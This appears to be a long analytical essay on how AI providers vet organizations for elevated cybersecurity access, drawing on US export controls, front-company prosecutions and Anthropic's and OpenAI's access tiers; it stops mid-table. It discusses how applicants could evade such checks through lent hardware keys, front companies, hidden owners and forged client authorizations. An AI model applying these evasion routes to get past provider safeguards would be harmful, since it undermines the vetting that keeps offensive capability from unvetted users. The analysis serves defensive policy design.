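The developer registers the app with Anthropic. The first time someone uses Claude in the app, the app requests a challenge from Anthropic and uses Apple's App Attest service to prove that it is an unmodified copy of the registered version. Anthropic then gives the device a one-hour access token and bills the developer's workspace. The system was still in beta in late 2026. Apple cautions that App Attest doesn't work in every type of app, and suggests that developers treat an unexpected rise in devices reporting that they don't support it as a possible sign of fraud.

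App Attest does not identify the user. Anthropic states that the tokens "carry no end-user identity" and leaves the developer to distinguish one user from another. Anthropic will issue a token to a genuine copy of the app whether a stranger or an employee downloaded it.

App Attest could still be useful for the products that Anthropic allows under Defense Access, in which customers get results from the model but can't direct it. Suppose a company sells an app that checks a customer's own phone for malware and never lets the customer write a prompt. A modified copy of the app might remove that restriction, and App Attest would help block such copies. The provider would trust the app's design, so it wouldn't need to know much about the customer. But this doesn't work for a penetration tester, who needs to write prompts that the app's developer couldn't have predicted.

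### Lending a device, and what it can't prove

A hardware key's security depends on its owner wanting to protect it. The FIDO Alliance carries an article arguing that a passkey nobody can copy makes a compromised account much harder to create and resell. This is probably true when a thief sells the account without the owner's knowledge, but it is less convincing when the owner is the seller and can hand over the device with its PIN.

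Because OpenAI lets users register a backup hardware key, an owner could lend the backup to a friend and keep using the account with the original. The owner could also keep both keys, sign in on a computer, and let someone else control that computer remotely. In either case, OpenAI would see a certified device producing valid signatures, just as it would if the owner were at the keyboard.

The rule still makes large-scale resale more expensive. The middlemen Qian described, who recruit people to pass identity checks, would also have to get a physical key for each account and either ship it or keep it connected. Shorter sessions mean somebody has to use the key more often.

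A fingerprint reader on the key makes casual lending harder, but the owner can still sign in and hand over the computer. The provider also couldn't learn what the user intends to do by checking more often, because a tester's key produces a valid signature whether the tester is about to run an authorized test or an illegal attack.

Software can sometimes provide slightly better evidence of purpose. If a firm's nightly scanner is instructed to examine only the firm's own code, and two employees must approve any change to those instructions, then the fact that a request came from the scanner suggests the request's purpose. But this evidence depends on how the firm controls the scanner, which an AI provider can't see from the scanner's token, so the provider has to decide whether to trust the firm.

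## What do export controls show about trusting an organization?

US export control is a close precedent for elevated access to AI, since the government must decide which companies to trust with dangerous goods. The government usually gives permission to a named organization, which promises to use the goods in a certain way, and officials sometimes visit to check that it does. The promises give the government leverage over a company. The visits are weaker evidence, because officials check very few shipments, and an inspector in a data center can count the chips but can't see who is using them over the internet.

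### How BIS approves a recipient

An American company that wants to export a controlled item often has to apply to BIS for a license. The application names the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS may attach conditions to the license, such as limits on where the recipient can keep the item. The exporter may also need an end-user statement, in which the recipient declares what it will do with the item and promises not to divert it.

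The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a committee letter (2026) that the average had been 38 days in 2023. Anthropic's targets for its two lower tiers are two days and two weeks.

Many exports don't need a license, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also publishes lists of recipients that call for more caution. Its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains that the listed recipients can be individuals and addresses as well as organizations, and that restrictions on them can apply to items that wouldn't otherwise need a license. BIS can also give a recipient a favorable status in advance.

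| Status | Reason for it | Effect on exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The recipient has taken part in activities that harm US security or foreign policy | They need a license for the items BIS specifies, and BIS often refuses |
| Unverified List | Officials couldn't confirm that the recipient is genuine and reliable | They lose most exceptions from licensing and need a signed statement from the recipient before other shipments |
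| Validated End-User | Several government agencies have reviewed the recipient and its sites | They can send approved items to approved sites without separate licenses |

BIS can grant licenses for companies on the Entity List, so the list's effect depends on who is running BIS. According to the annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the list, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. The Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

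The list also goes out of date if nobody maintains it. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, but Warren wrote in late July 2026 that it had added none since October 9, 2025. Warren also cited reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. A customer's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the customer is safe.

### Approval in advance

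The Validated End-User program is the part of export control that most resembles a grant of elevated access. The US Bureau of Industry and Security created it in 2007 for companies in China and India that regularly buy controlled goods for civilian use. According to the bureau's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, last updated in 2017, someone with legal authority to bind the applicant must sign a letter promising to follow the program's rules, keep records and let US officials inspect the company's sites. A committee from several agencies then decides whether the company is reliable.

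Approval covers only particular items at particular addresses. If BIS approves one of a company's two factories, the company can't move the items to the other. AI providers do something similar when they limit a company's access to selected workspaces or projects.

The approval has no expiry date, but the company must report important changes, and BIS can revoke the approval at any time. In September 2025, BIS revoked approvals in China as part of ending unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories there.

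BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a much more detailed version that followed in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to control where advanced chips could go. Applicants from most countries would have had to accept audits and document who owned the data center, how they protected the building, how they vetted staff and suppliers, and what they allowed customers to do.

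These requirements came closer to what an AI provider needs to know, because they covered the organization's own customers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so there is little evidence on whether the requirements would have worked.

### What happens in an end-use check

BIS tests some recipients' promises through end-use checks. It makes a pre-license check before a shipment, to see whether the recipient is genuine, and a post-shipment verification afterward, to see where the item is and how the recipient uses it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a report from the department's internal watchdog, describes the process:

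1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for a risky shipment, recipient or destination, and proposes a check.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. An official, usually an export control officer posted abroad, visits the site. The officer looks for the item, compares its use with the license and collects evidence, such as photographs and invoices.
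4. The officer writes a report and recommends a rating, which a supervisor in BIS confirms or changes.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list, so that future license applications involving it get more scrutiny.

A "favorable" rating means the recipient is using the item as the license and the regulations allow. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user, and a specialist should open an investigation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check. According to FinIntegrity, an organization that works on financial crime, this typically happens because nobody can find the company at its address, the company doesn't answer messages, or it can't produce the item.

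Sometimes the foreign government blocks the visit. China allowed no checks for more than two years, until BIS introduced deadlines in 2022. If a government doesn't allow a check within 60 days, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days may move it to the Entity List. Axelrod (2023), who ran export enforcement at the time, told Congress that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after it introduced the deadlines. He had an interest in the policy looking successful, but the increase from zero was large enough to suggest that the deadlines worked.

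A failed check also hurts the American seller. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* warns exporters that they may lose the ability to ship to a customer that doesn't pass, so they have a reason to press customers to cooperate.

### How many checks, and with what results

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before the goods shipped. Officers posted abroad carried out about 1,620 of the checks (88%). The year before, they conducted more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to legislative text from the House Rules Committee (2026).

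The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 officers overseas to do these checks in mid-2025, in cities including Beijing, Dubai and Singapore, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). At that staffing level, each would have averaged about 135 checks a year. In July 2026, Kessler asked Congress for enough money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The figure of 25 may include positions or staff that the earlier figure left out, so the number of inspectors may not have doubled.

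BIS doesn't say in its annual report how many of the 2025 checks had unfavorable results. The inspector general's audit has a breakdown for an earlier group of 676 checks, which BIS made mainly because of concerns about goods reaching Russia or Belarus:

| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Share of both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 143 | 401 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 36 | 6% |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 14% |

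Officers were more than twice as likely to come away without an answer as to find signs of a violation. BIS argued that a combined rate of almost 20% for these two results showed the checks were effective. That is a fair point about the companies it visited, but the figures don't measure how common violations are, because specialists chose recipients that looked risky and didn't all choose them the same way. One senior official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some specialists searched a year of shipments, others searched up to five years, and most didn't seem to use the bureau's own guide to priorities.

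The State Department runs a separate program for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that less than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable. The two programs cover different goods and choose cases differently, so comparing their results wouldn't show which buyers are more honest.

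BIS checks a tiny share of exports to China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 post-shipment checks for about 1.79 million of those exports in fiscal 2024, or about one per 10,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its authority or, like farm products, pose little risk. The share of risky shipments it checks must therefore be higher, but neither audit gives that figure.

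BIS also failed to finish some of the checks it had chosen. Of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open long after staff should have closed them, and for 23 of those, the visit had never happened. BIS managers didn't know until the auditors told them, partly because the bureau's software couldn't flag overdue checks.

Follow-up was often slow even when an officer had reported a problem. In the Russia group, BIS took more than a year to put 23 of the 94 unverified recipients on its watch list and left another 15 off. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

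### AI chips and remote users

BIS doesn't report separately on what its checks of AI chips found. The best-known case came to light through a criminal investigation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American company Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation, but it doesn't say in its annual report whether an end-use check contributed.

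An officer's check only confirms where the servers are at the time of the visit, and the owner can move them the next day. More frequent visits would help, as would a device that reported its own location.

Neither would help much if a company left the chips in place and rented them to someone abroad. Suppose BIS licenses 1,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia. An officer visits, counts 1,000 chips, matches their serial numbers to the license and gives the site a favorable rating. But a developer in Shenzhen is training a model on half of them through a cloud account. No chip has moved, so the officer could discover this only by examining the data center's customer records and finding out who was behind each account.

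Gibson Dunn reports that after the United States tightened its chip rules in 2022 and 2023, organizations in restricted countries increasingly got around them by using foreign data centers and cloud services. In response, the AI Diffusion Rule would have made some licensing exemptions conditional on a company not renting AI computing power to those countries. The administration dropped that condition when it stopped enforcing the rule.

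The problem affects large and well-known recipients too. Warren's letter criticizes BIS for giving G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a license, despite reported concerns about technology reaching China. BIS says its agreement with the Emirates includes strong security conditions. If those conditions cover only the buildings and machines, they won't determine who may use the chips remotely.

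### Proposals to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. They would have had to collect details such as each customer's name, address and means of payment, verify the customer's identity, and make sure foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

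The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and the Trump administration doesn't appear to have revived it. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the BIS office responsible for rules on technology supply chains was concentrating on connected cars and would consider other sectors later.

The rule would have given the government information it can't get by visiting a data center. But like other checks on account holders, it wouldn't have exposed a verified customer that secretly passed its access to someone else.

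The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item, such as an AI chip, over a network. The House passed it in January 2026, but it still wasn't law when Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign users that June. The Act would work best alongside a measure that has cloud companies identify their remote users, since BIS needs both the power to stop those users and a way to know who they are.

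### Lists of approved AI customers

In the summer of 2026 the US government went beyond controlling chips and began to approve organizations for early access to AI models. On June 26, the Commerce Department let more than 100 listed institutions use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the administration had approved these customers and that OpenAI didn't name them.

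OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and hoped to release the model more widely within weeks. It objected to making such a process permanent. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration approved a broad launch by July 8, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

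Constantin's (2026) *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report from mid-July that the administration was now deciding which organizations could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program that gives member companies the most advanced models before the public. Companies wanted to join, but outsiders were unclear about how membership worked. The administration reportedly completed the wider framework for these reviews in early August and declined to publish it.

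The administration acted mainly because it worried about hacking after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for examining advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Giving a few organizations access during that period could plausibly help them repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm but accepted that there was "some truth" in its warnings.

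Critics doubted the evidence and the process. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Anthropic's Fable model and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. His objection to the order against Anthropic applies less directly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI agreed to restrict. OpenAI did say that Sol hadn't crossed the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

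The Center for American Progress argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It also warns that an administration with secret criteria could favor its allies, for example by approving one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's. This example is hypothetical, and the article doesn't identify any organization excluded for political reasons. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to authorize this openly, with review by the courts.

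The strongest objection is to secrecy, and export control supports it. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Entity List, the Unverified List and the list of Validated End-Users. Its *Control Policy* (2024) includes criteria for changing the Unverified List and a procedure for asking to leave it. A company that fails to become a Validated End-User can ask the committee to reconsider. By contrast, a security firm that the trusted partner program turned down would have no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether the approved organizations are better defenders than the rest or only better connected. The government might have to keep some details of its reviews secret, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't publish general criteria.

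### What carries over to AI access

An organization, unlike a workspace or an API key, can make promises that still bind it after the employee who signed them leaves. If an operations manager signs a Validated End-User letter and resigns a month later, the company is still bound by it. An AI provider can rely on this when it accepts a security firm's declaration about background checks or company-controlled devices.

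A government can also fine an organization. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS imposed a maximum penalty of $252 million on Applied Materials for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Peters still considers the limits too low to deter violations.

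A similar formula would work less well for AI access. If a firm spent $2,000 on a model and used it to break into a hospital, twice the value would be only $4,000, so a regulator could fine the firm at most $374,000 for that violation. A penalty based on the harm would make more sense. An AI provider can't impose fines, but it can sue for breach of contract or end the firm's access.

The largest recent export fines also fell on sellers, which are usually easier for US authorities to reach than foreign buyers. BIS fined Exyte, an engineering company, $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to listed companies. A comparable rule for AI would penalize a provider that carelessly approved a bad customer. This would encourage better vetting but might also lead providers to reject small firms whose business wasn't worth the risk.

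The biggest difference between export controls and AI access is what the seller can see after approval. An exporter usually loses sight of a machine once it is delivered, and BIS may need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect it again. An AI provider receives every request on its own servers, so it can find out whether an approved firm has started attacking live systems without sending officers to check, and it can stop answering at once. But it can't tell from a request who typed it or whether the system's owner gave permission.

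Inspections could help a provider check that tests were authorized. Anthropic already requires some Red Team Access applicants to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test. A provider could also require firms to agree to audits, as Validated End-Users do. It would pick past tests from its own log and ask the firm for the signed authorization behind each one. Because the log is complete, the provider could choose tests at random, whereas BIS specialists have to guess which shipments deserve a visit.

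The chance of catching violations would depend on how many tests the provider examined. If a share p of a firm's tests were unauthorized and the provider examined n of the firm's tests at random, the chance of finding at least one unauthorized test would be about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a sample of 20, that chance would be 88% if a tenth of the firm's tests were unauthorized, but only 18% if one in 100 were. Audits would therefore probably catch a firm that regularly ignored the rules but miss a single tester who did so once.

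The provider would also need to copy the deadlines that BIS introduced for China. If a firm could ignore a request for documents without losing access, a dishonest firm would do so. A provider could suspend the grant if the documents didn't arrive within a fixed period, and restore it when they did. Firms that need a client's consent to share a contract could have more time.

A testing firm could still forge a client's authorization, so the provider would sometimes have to contact the client directly. Even that wouldn't be enough if the same people secretly controlled both the firm and its client.

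## How can a provider tell a real company from a front?

A provider can confirm that a company exists far more easily than it can find out who is behind it. A front company hides the real buyer or user of something. Some fronts are shell companies, which do little or no business of their own. Others do real work for real customers while secretly acting for somebody else. Asking for evidence of past work can expose a shell, but a working business with a hidden owner will have plenty of it, so a provider also has to look into ownership.

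### What registration proves

Registering a company creates a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A public register typically lists the company's name, number, address and date of registration. A provider can compare these details with an application to catch somebody who has invented a company.

A register entry doesn't show whether a company does the work it claims. Many registrars record what a founder files without investigating it, and in most US states a founder can form a company within days for a small fee. If the owner of the 40-person security firm from the earlier example laid off the staff and sold the company to a stranger, the register would still show an active company with the same number and incorporation date.

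A company with no business activity doesn't necessarily have bad intent. A corporate group may form a company only to hold a building or a patent, and most startups begin without customers.

### Who owns the company

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. If a holding company owns all of a security firm, and one woman owns 80% of the holding company, she is the firm's beneficial owner, even though only the holding company appears on the firm's list of shareholders. Laws often set the ownership threshold at about 25%. Many also count someone who controls a company by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors.

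The United States came close to having a broad register of these people. The Corporate Transparency Act would have required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury Department. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, though they don't have to name owners who are US persons. The public can't search the database, which Congress intended for law enforcement and other government agencies, and for banks that have a customer's consent.

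EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, and for a few years anyone could consult them. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that general public access interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify, but only to prevent the transaction from being linked to money laundering or related crimes. An AI provider worried about hacking might not meet that condition.

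So the provider usually has to ask the customer who owns it, or buy ownership records from a private company that compiles them. A customer can lie, but the lie gives the provider a clear reason to end the contract and may help a prosecutor later.

### The 50 percent rule

US export control had a similar problem with subsidiaries. The Entity List traditionally covered the companies it named and their branches, but not their subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. A listed company could form a new subsidiary abroad, and the restrictions wouldn't apply to it until BIS listed it too.

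BIS tried to close this gap on September 29, 2025, with its Affiliates Rule. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company "owned, directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed companies or by other companies it already covers. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions.

BIS gives an example in which two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their stakes total 50%, so the rule covers C. C owns half of Company D, so the rule covers D as well. The table adds one more company to this chain and compares it with a chain in which B's stake is one percentage point smaller. It assumes no listed company holds any of the remaining shares.

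| Company | Owners that matter | Listed companies' share, multiplied down the chain | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A with 35%, B with 15% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C with 50% | 25% | Yes |
| E | D with 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| C, with a smaller stake for B | A with 35%, B with 14% | 49% | No |
| D, as a subsidiary of that C | C with 100% | 49% | No |

Because BIS applies the ownership threshold separately at each level instead of multiplying the stakes, the rule can cover a company in which listed parties have an economic interest of 12.5% and miss one in which they have 49%. This method makes some sense, since a parent can direct a subsidiary without a claim to most of its profits. But the sharp threshold gives listed parties a reason to keep their combined stake just below half.

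BIS tried to limit this by treating a significant minority stake, or a shared board member, as a warning sign that the exporter has to investigate. It can also still add a company to the list individually. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer but not how much, it must determine the size of the stake, get a license or find an exception that applies. The exporter is liable for an unlicensed export even if it made an honest mistake about ownership.

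BIS expected this part of the rule to produce only about 170 more license applications a year. Exporters would do most of the work, since they could no longer rely on checking a buyer's name against a government list. Kharon, which sells research on corporate ownership, notes that the rule doesn't cover US companies, a listed company's unlisted parent, or companies that a listed party controls but owns less than half of.

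The rule applied for only about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) advised companies to use the year to learn more about their customers' owners, because the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. BIS then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked the extension to negotiations on a broader deal with China.

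In early December 2026 the older standard therefore applies, and a separate subsidiary generally isn't covered by its parent's listing. An exporter still can't knowingly sell to a listed company through a front. According to Kharon, BIS has warned that using an unlisted affiliate as a front or shell for a listed company would probably break export law. To apply that warning, the exporter has to know what the affiliate is doing, which is harder to establish than how much of it the parent owns.

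### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic adopted its own ownership rule a few weeks before BIS did and hasn't suspended it. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic now bars any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organization operates. This includes organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

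Anthropic gave legal compulsion as its main reason for the rule. A government such as China's can require a company to share data or help its intelligence services, and the company's staff may be unable to refuse even if they object. Anthropic also feared that such companies would copy its models through distillation. The rule covers all of Anthropic's services, so it excludes a company before elevated access is considered.

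Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's regional rules as barring people in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies in which people or organizations from there hold a controlling stake. Russian media reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced changes from November 12, but Meduza compared the regional rules from May and November and found them identical.

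Anthropic and BIS start from different lists of owners. BIS looks for particular companies that it has listed, while Anthropic looks at where an owner is based. They also treat a stake of about half differently. In this table, the customer is a software company in Singapore:

| Owner of the Singapore company | BIS's Affiliates Rule, when in force | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A listed Chinese company with 60% | Covered | Barred |
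| An unlisted Chinese company with 60% | Not covered | Barred |
| A listed Chinese company with exactly 50% | Covered | Barred if its ownership gives it control |
| A listed Chinese company with 49% | Not covered, but a warning sign to investigate | Barred if its ownership gives it control |

Whether a Chinese company with a 49% stake controls the business depends heavily on the other shareholders. If hundreds of small investors hold the remaining 51%, the Chinese company can probably choose the directors. If the founder holds all 51%, the Chinese company probably can't, unless a separate agreement gives it that right. Anthropic's wider test of control can account for this difference, unlike BIS's percentage. But an honest company with a large Chinese investor can't easily predict whether Anthropic will accept it, because the announcement doesn't define control.

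The rule hasn't kept every such company out. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to get around it. Anthropic responded by increasing its detection efforts. A small company with an obscure owner would presumably be harder to find than ByteDance or Ant Group, which are famous and have well-known subsidiaries.

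BIS began using another ownership test in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

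This partly addresses the earlier example of a developer in Shenzhen that rents chips in Malaysia, because the deal may now require a license even though the chips never move. But the data center has to know who its customer's ultimate parent is. If the developer rents through a front in Singapore and hides the connection, the data center may see only a Singaporean customer.

### How prosecutors found chip fronts

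In three federal cases, prosecutors allege that companies bought AI chips in the United States and sent them to China. All three companies had genuine registrations.

In August 2025, the Justice Department charged two people with using ALX Solutions, a California company, to export chips and other technology to China without licenses. Prosecutors said the company opened shortly after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2022, and that the exports continued until July 2025. Export records showed more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. According to the complaint, a US export officer couldn't confirm one declared delivery in Singapore, and the supposed customer didn't exist at the address given.

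In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that used Janford Realtor, a Florida company. Prosecutors said that, despite its name, the company had never taken part in a real estate deal. They accused the group of sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further exports, of ten supercomputers containing Nvidia H100 chips and of 50 H200 chips. The group had allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China for the goods.

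In the largest of the three cases, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme came from China.

All three companies would have passed a check of their registration numbers. The evidence against them came largely from comparing what they declared with where the money came from, where the goods went or what business they did. A provider can make some of the same comparisons. For example, if a small testing firm in Ohio pays its bills from a seemingly unrelated company's account in Hong Kong, the provider can ask why. The explanation may be innocent, such as a parent company paying for its subsidiaries' software.

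We can't tell from these cases how many fronts escape notice, because only the ones that investigators caught have a public record. Chips also come with shipping documents and serial numbers, while a front with model access can pass on the answers by email.

An established company with a real business can also be involved in diversion, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case mentioned earlier. Checks meant to expose empty companies would have found nothing wrong there.

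### Which checks make a front more expensive?

Anthropic's Red Team Access requires a small testing firm without a recognized credential to have a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A front could fake or buy much of this, so the value of each requirement depends on how much time, money and risk it would add for the front.

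The age requirement is easy to check and stops someone from forming a company this week and applying next week. It also makes a ban harder to evade, since a newly formed replacement would have to wait a year. But patient groups can form companies in advance. ALX Solutions had allegedly been exporting for more than two years when prosecutors acted, so it would have met a one-year requirement for most of that time. A company also keeps its formation date when it is sold, so a new owner inherits its age.

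Public information about a firm's services is the weakest evidence, because anyone can make a website. Older records that the firm doesn't control, such as a conference program or a client's public tender, are more useful.

The certificates are stronger evidence because some well-known offensive security exams require the candidate to break into practice systems. A front would have to recruit two people who can do that, or get them to lend their names. A provider can check a certificate with its issuer, but a genuine certificate doesn't prove that the tester works for the firm, so the provider should also ask the tester directly.

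Past work is the evidence closest to what the firm wants to do with the model. Anthropic accepts redacted documents. Redaction protects clients but may remove the names a reviewer needs to check the documents. A reference is more useful if the reviewer finds the client's phone number somewhere other than the application. Even then, a client secretly controlled by the same people as the firm would give a glowing reference. The reviewer could compare the two companies' directors and addresses, or ask for a second client from a different industry.

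Accreditation transfers some of this work to an outside body. Anthropic accepts schemes such as CREST, an international body that assesses testing companies, and CHECK, a British government scheme. An accreditor usually examines a company's methods and staff over weeks or months, and its own reputation suffers if it approves a fake. But accreditors are mainly concerned with the quality of a company's work, so a skilled firm with a hidden foreign owner could still deserve its accreditation.

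Anthropic treats several other credentials as equivalent, but some are easier to get than others. A firm with a recent credit in the CVE list, which may require finding only one flaw, can qualify without meeting the one-year requirement or showing two certificates. AI models can now help people find flaws, so a single credit is probably becoming easier to earn. A reviewer would be wise to look more closely at a new firm whose only credential is a credit for one minor flaw.

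Requiring a company to name its officers also makes a front harder to run. Anthropic already identifies the person who applies and the officer who signs off on any service for outside customers. With a real name, investigators have someone to question, and the provider can notice if the same person turns up at a new company after a ban. A front can pay someone to lend their name, but that person then has reason to fear prosecution and may talk.

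These checks work better if they draw on independent sources. An applicant can repeat a lie in three documents it wrote itself, but is unlikely to get the same lie into a certificate, a past client's reference and a payment record. Anthropic also requires the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. But its published list of evidence for small testing firms doesn't include a statement of beneficial ownership. Anthropic may look into ownership during its review, since it considers whether somebody could compel an applicant to hand over access. A firm with a simple structure could, with little extra work, provide a signed statement naming everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has the power to appoint its directors.

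A provider's verification of a company also goes out of date when the company changes owners. Anthropic reserves the right to review or withdraw access at any time, but it can't respond to a change of ownership it doesn't know about. A provider could require customers to report such changes, as BIS does for its Validated End-Users.

### Honest firms that fail

Stricter checks also turn away more honest firms. Suppose 1,000 firms apply and 20 are fronts. If the checks stop 80% of the fronts and wrongly reject 10% of the honest firms, the provider approves four fronts and rejects 98 honest firms. The share of fronts falls from 2% of applicants to less than 0.5% of approved firms, but about 86% of the rejected firms are honest. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. But when fronts are rare, most rejected firms are likely to be honest, because even a small error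 rate affects many honest applicants.

Anthropic's conditions for small firms probably exclude some legitimate applicants in predictable ways. New companies and people who work alone can't meet them. Neither can two excellent testers who learned on the job and never paid for an exam. A firm whose clients are hospitals or government agencies may have contracts that forbid it to name a client or show even a redacted report. Firms outside the countries where the familiar schemes operate may have local credentials that a reviewer doesn't recognize, or be listed in a company register that the reviewer can't search online.

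Ownership rules exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Under Anthropic's regional rule, an employee of a Russian company can't use Claude from Berlin, even to protect a hospital. Meduza reported in October that some users said they had lost their accounts after verification showed they had Russian passports. If that is accurate, a rule about location and company control has in practice affected people because of their nationality. An émigré who founded a security firm abroad might be affected in this way, and would have no simple way to prove that the Russian government has no influence over the firm.

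A provider can reduce these burdens by accepting different evidence for the same fact. A tester without a certificate could take a supervised practical exam. A client who can't allow a firm to release a report might still confirm by phone that the work took place. Anthropic lets an applicant try again after seven days, and a firm that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. A new firm could therefore spend its first year doing defensive work under Defense Access and build a record the provider can see for itself. Its penetration testers would still have to wait, and a client who needs a test this month may hire a larger firm instead.

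## What goes wrong when the approved workspace is not the one in use?

Even an honest and competent firm benefits from its approval only once someone attaches it to the right workspace or project. If an administrator picks the wrong one, or an employee works outside the right one, the model may refuse people the provider meant to trust. It may also relax its safeguards for people nobody vetted, because their requests come from a workspace or project that has the approval.

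Mistaken refusals are noticed quickly because testers who can't work will complain. Hardly anyone reports getting too much help, so unapproved access can last until somebody checks the settings or misuses the model.

### The nightly scanner at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI approves the 40-person security firm from the earlier example for Daybreak Blue, and the firm wants its nightly scanner to check its code with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI sets several conditions that the scanner's request must meet before the model refuses less:

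| Condition | Typical mistake | What the firm sees |
|---|---|---|
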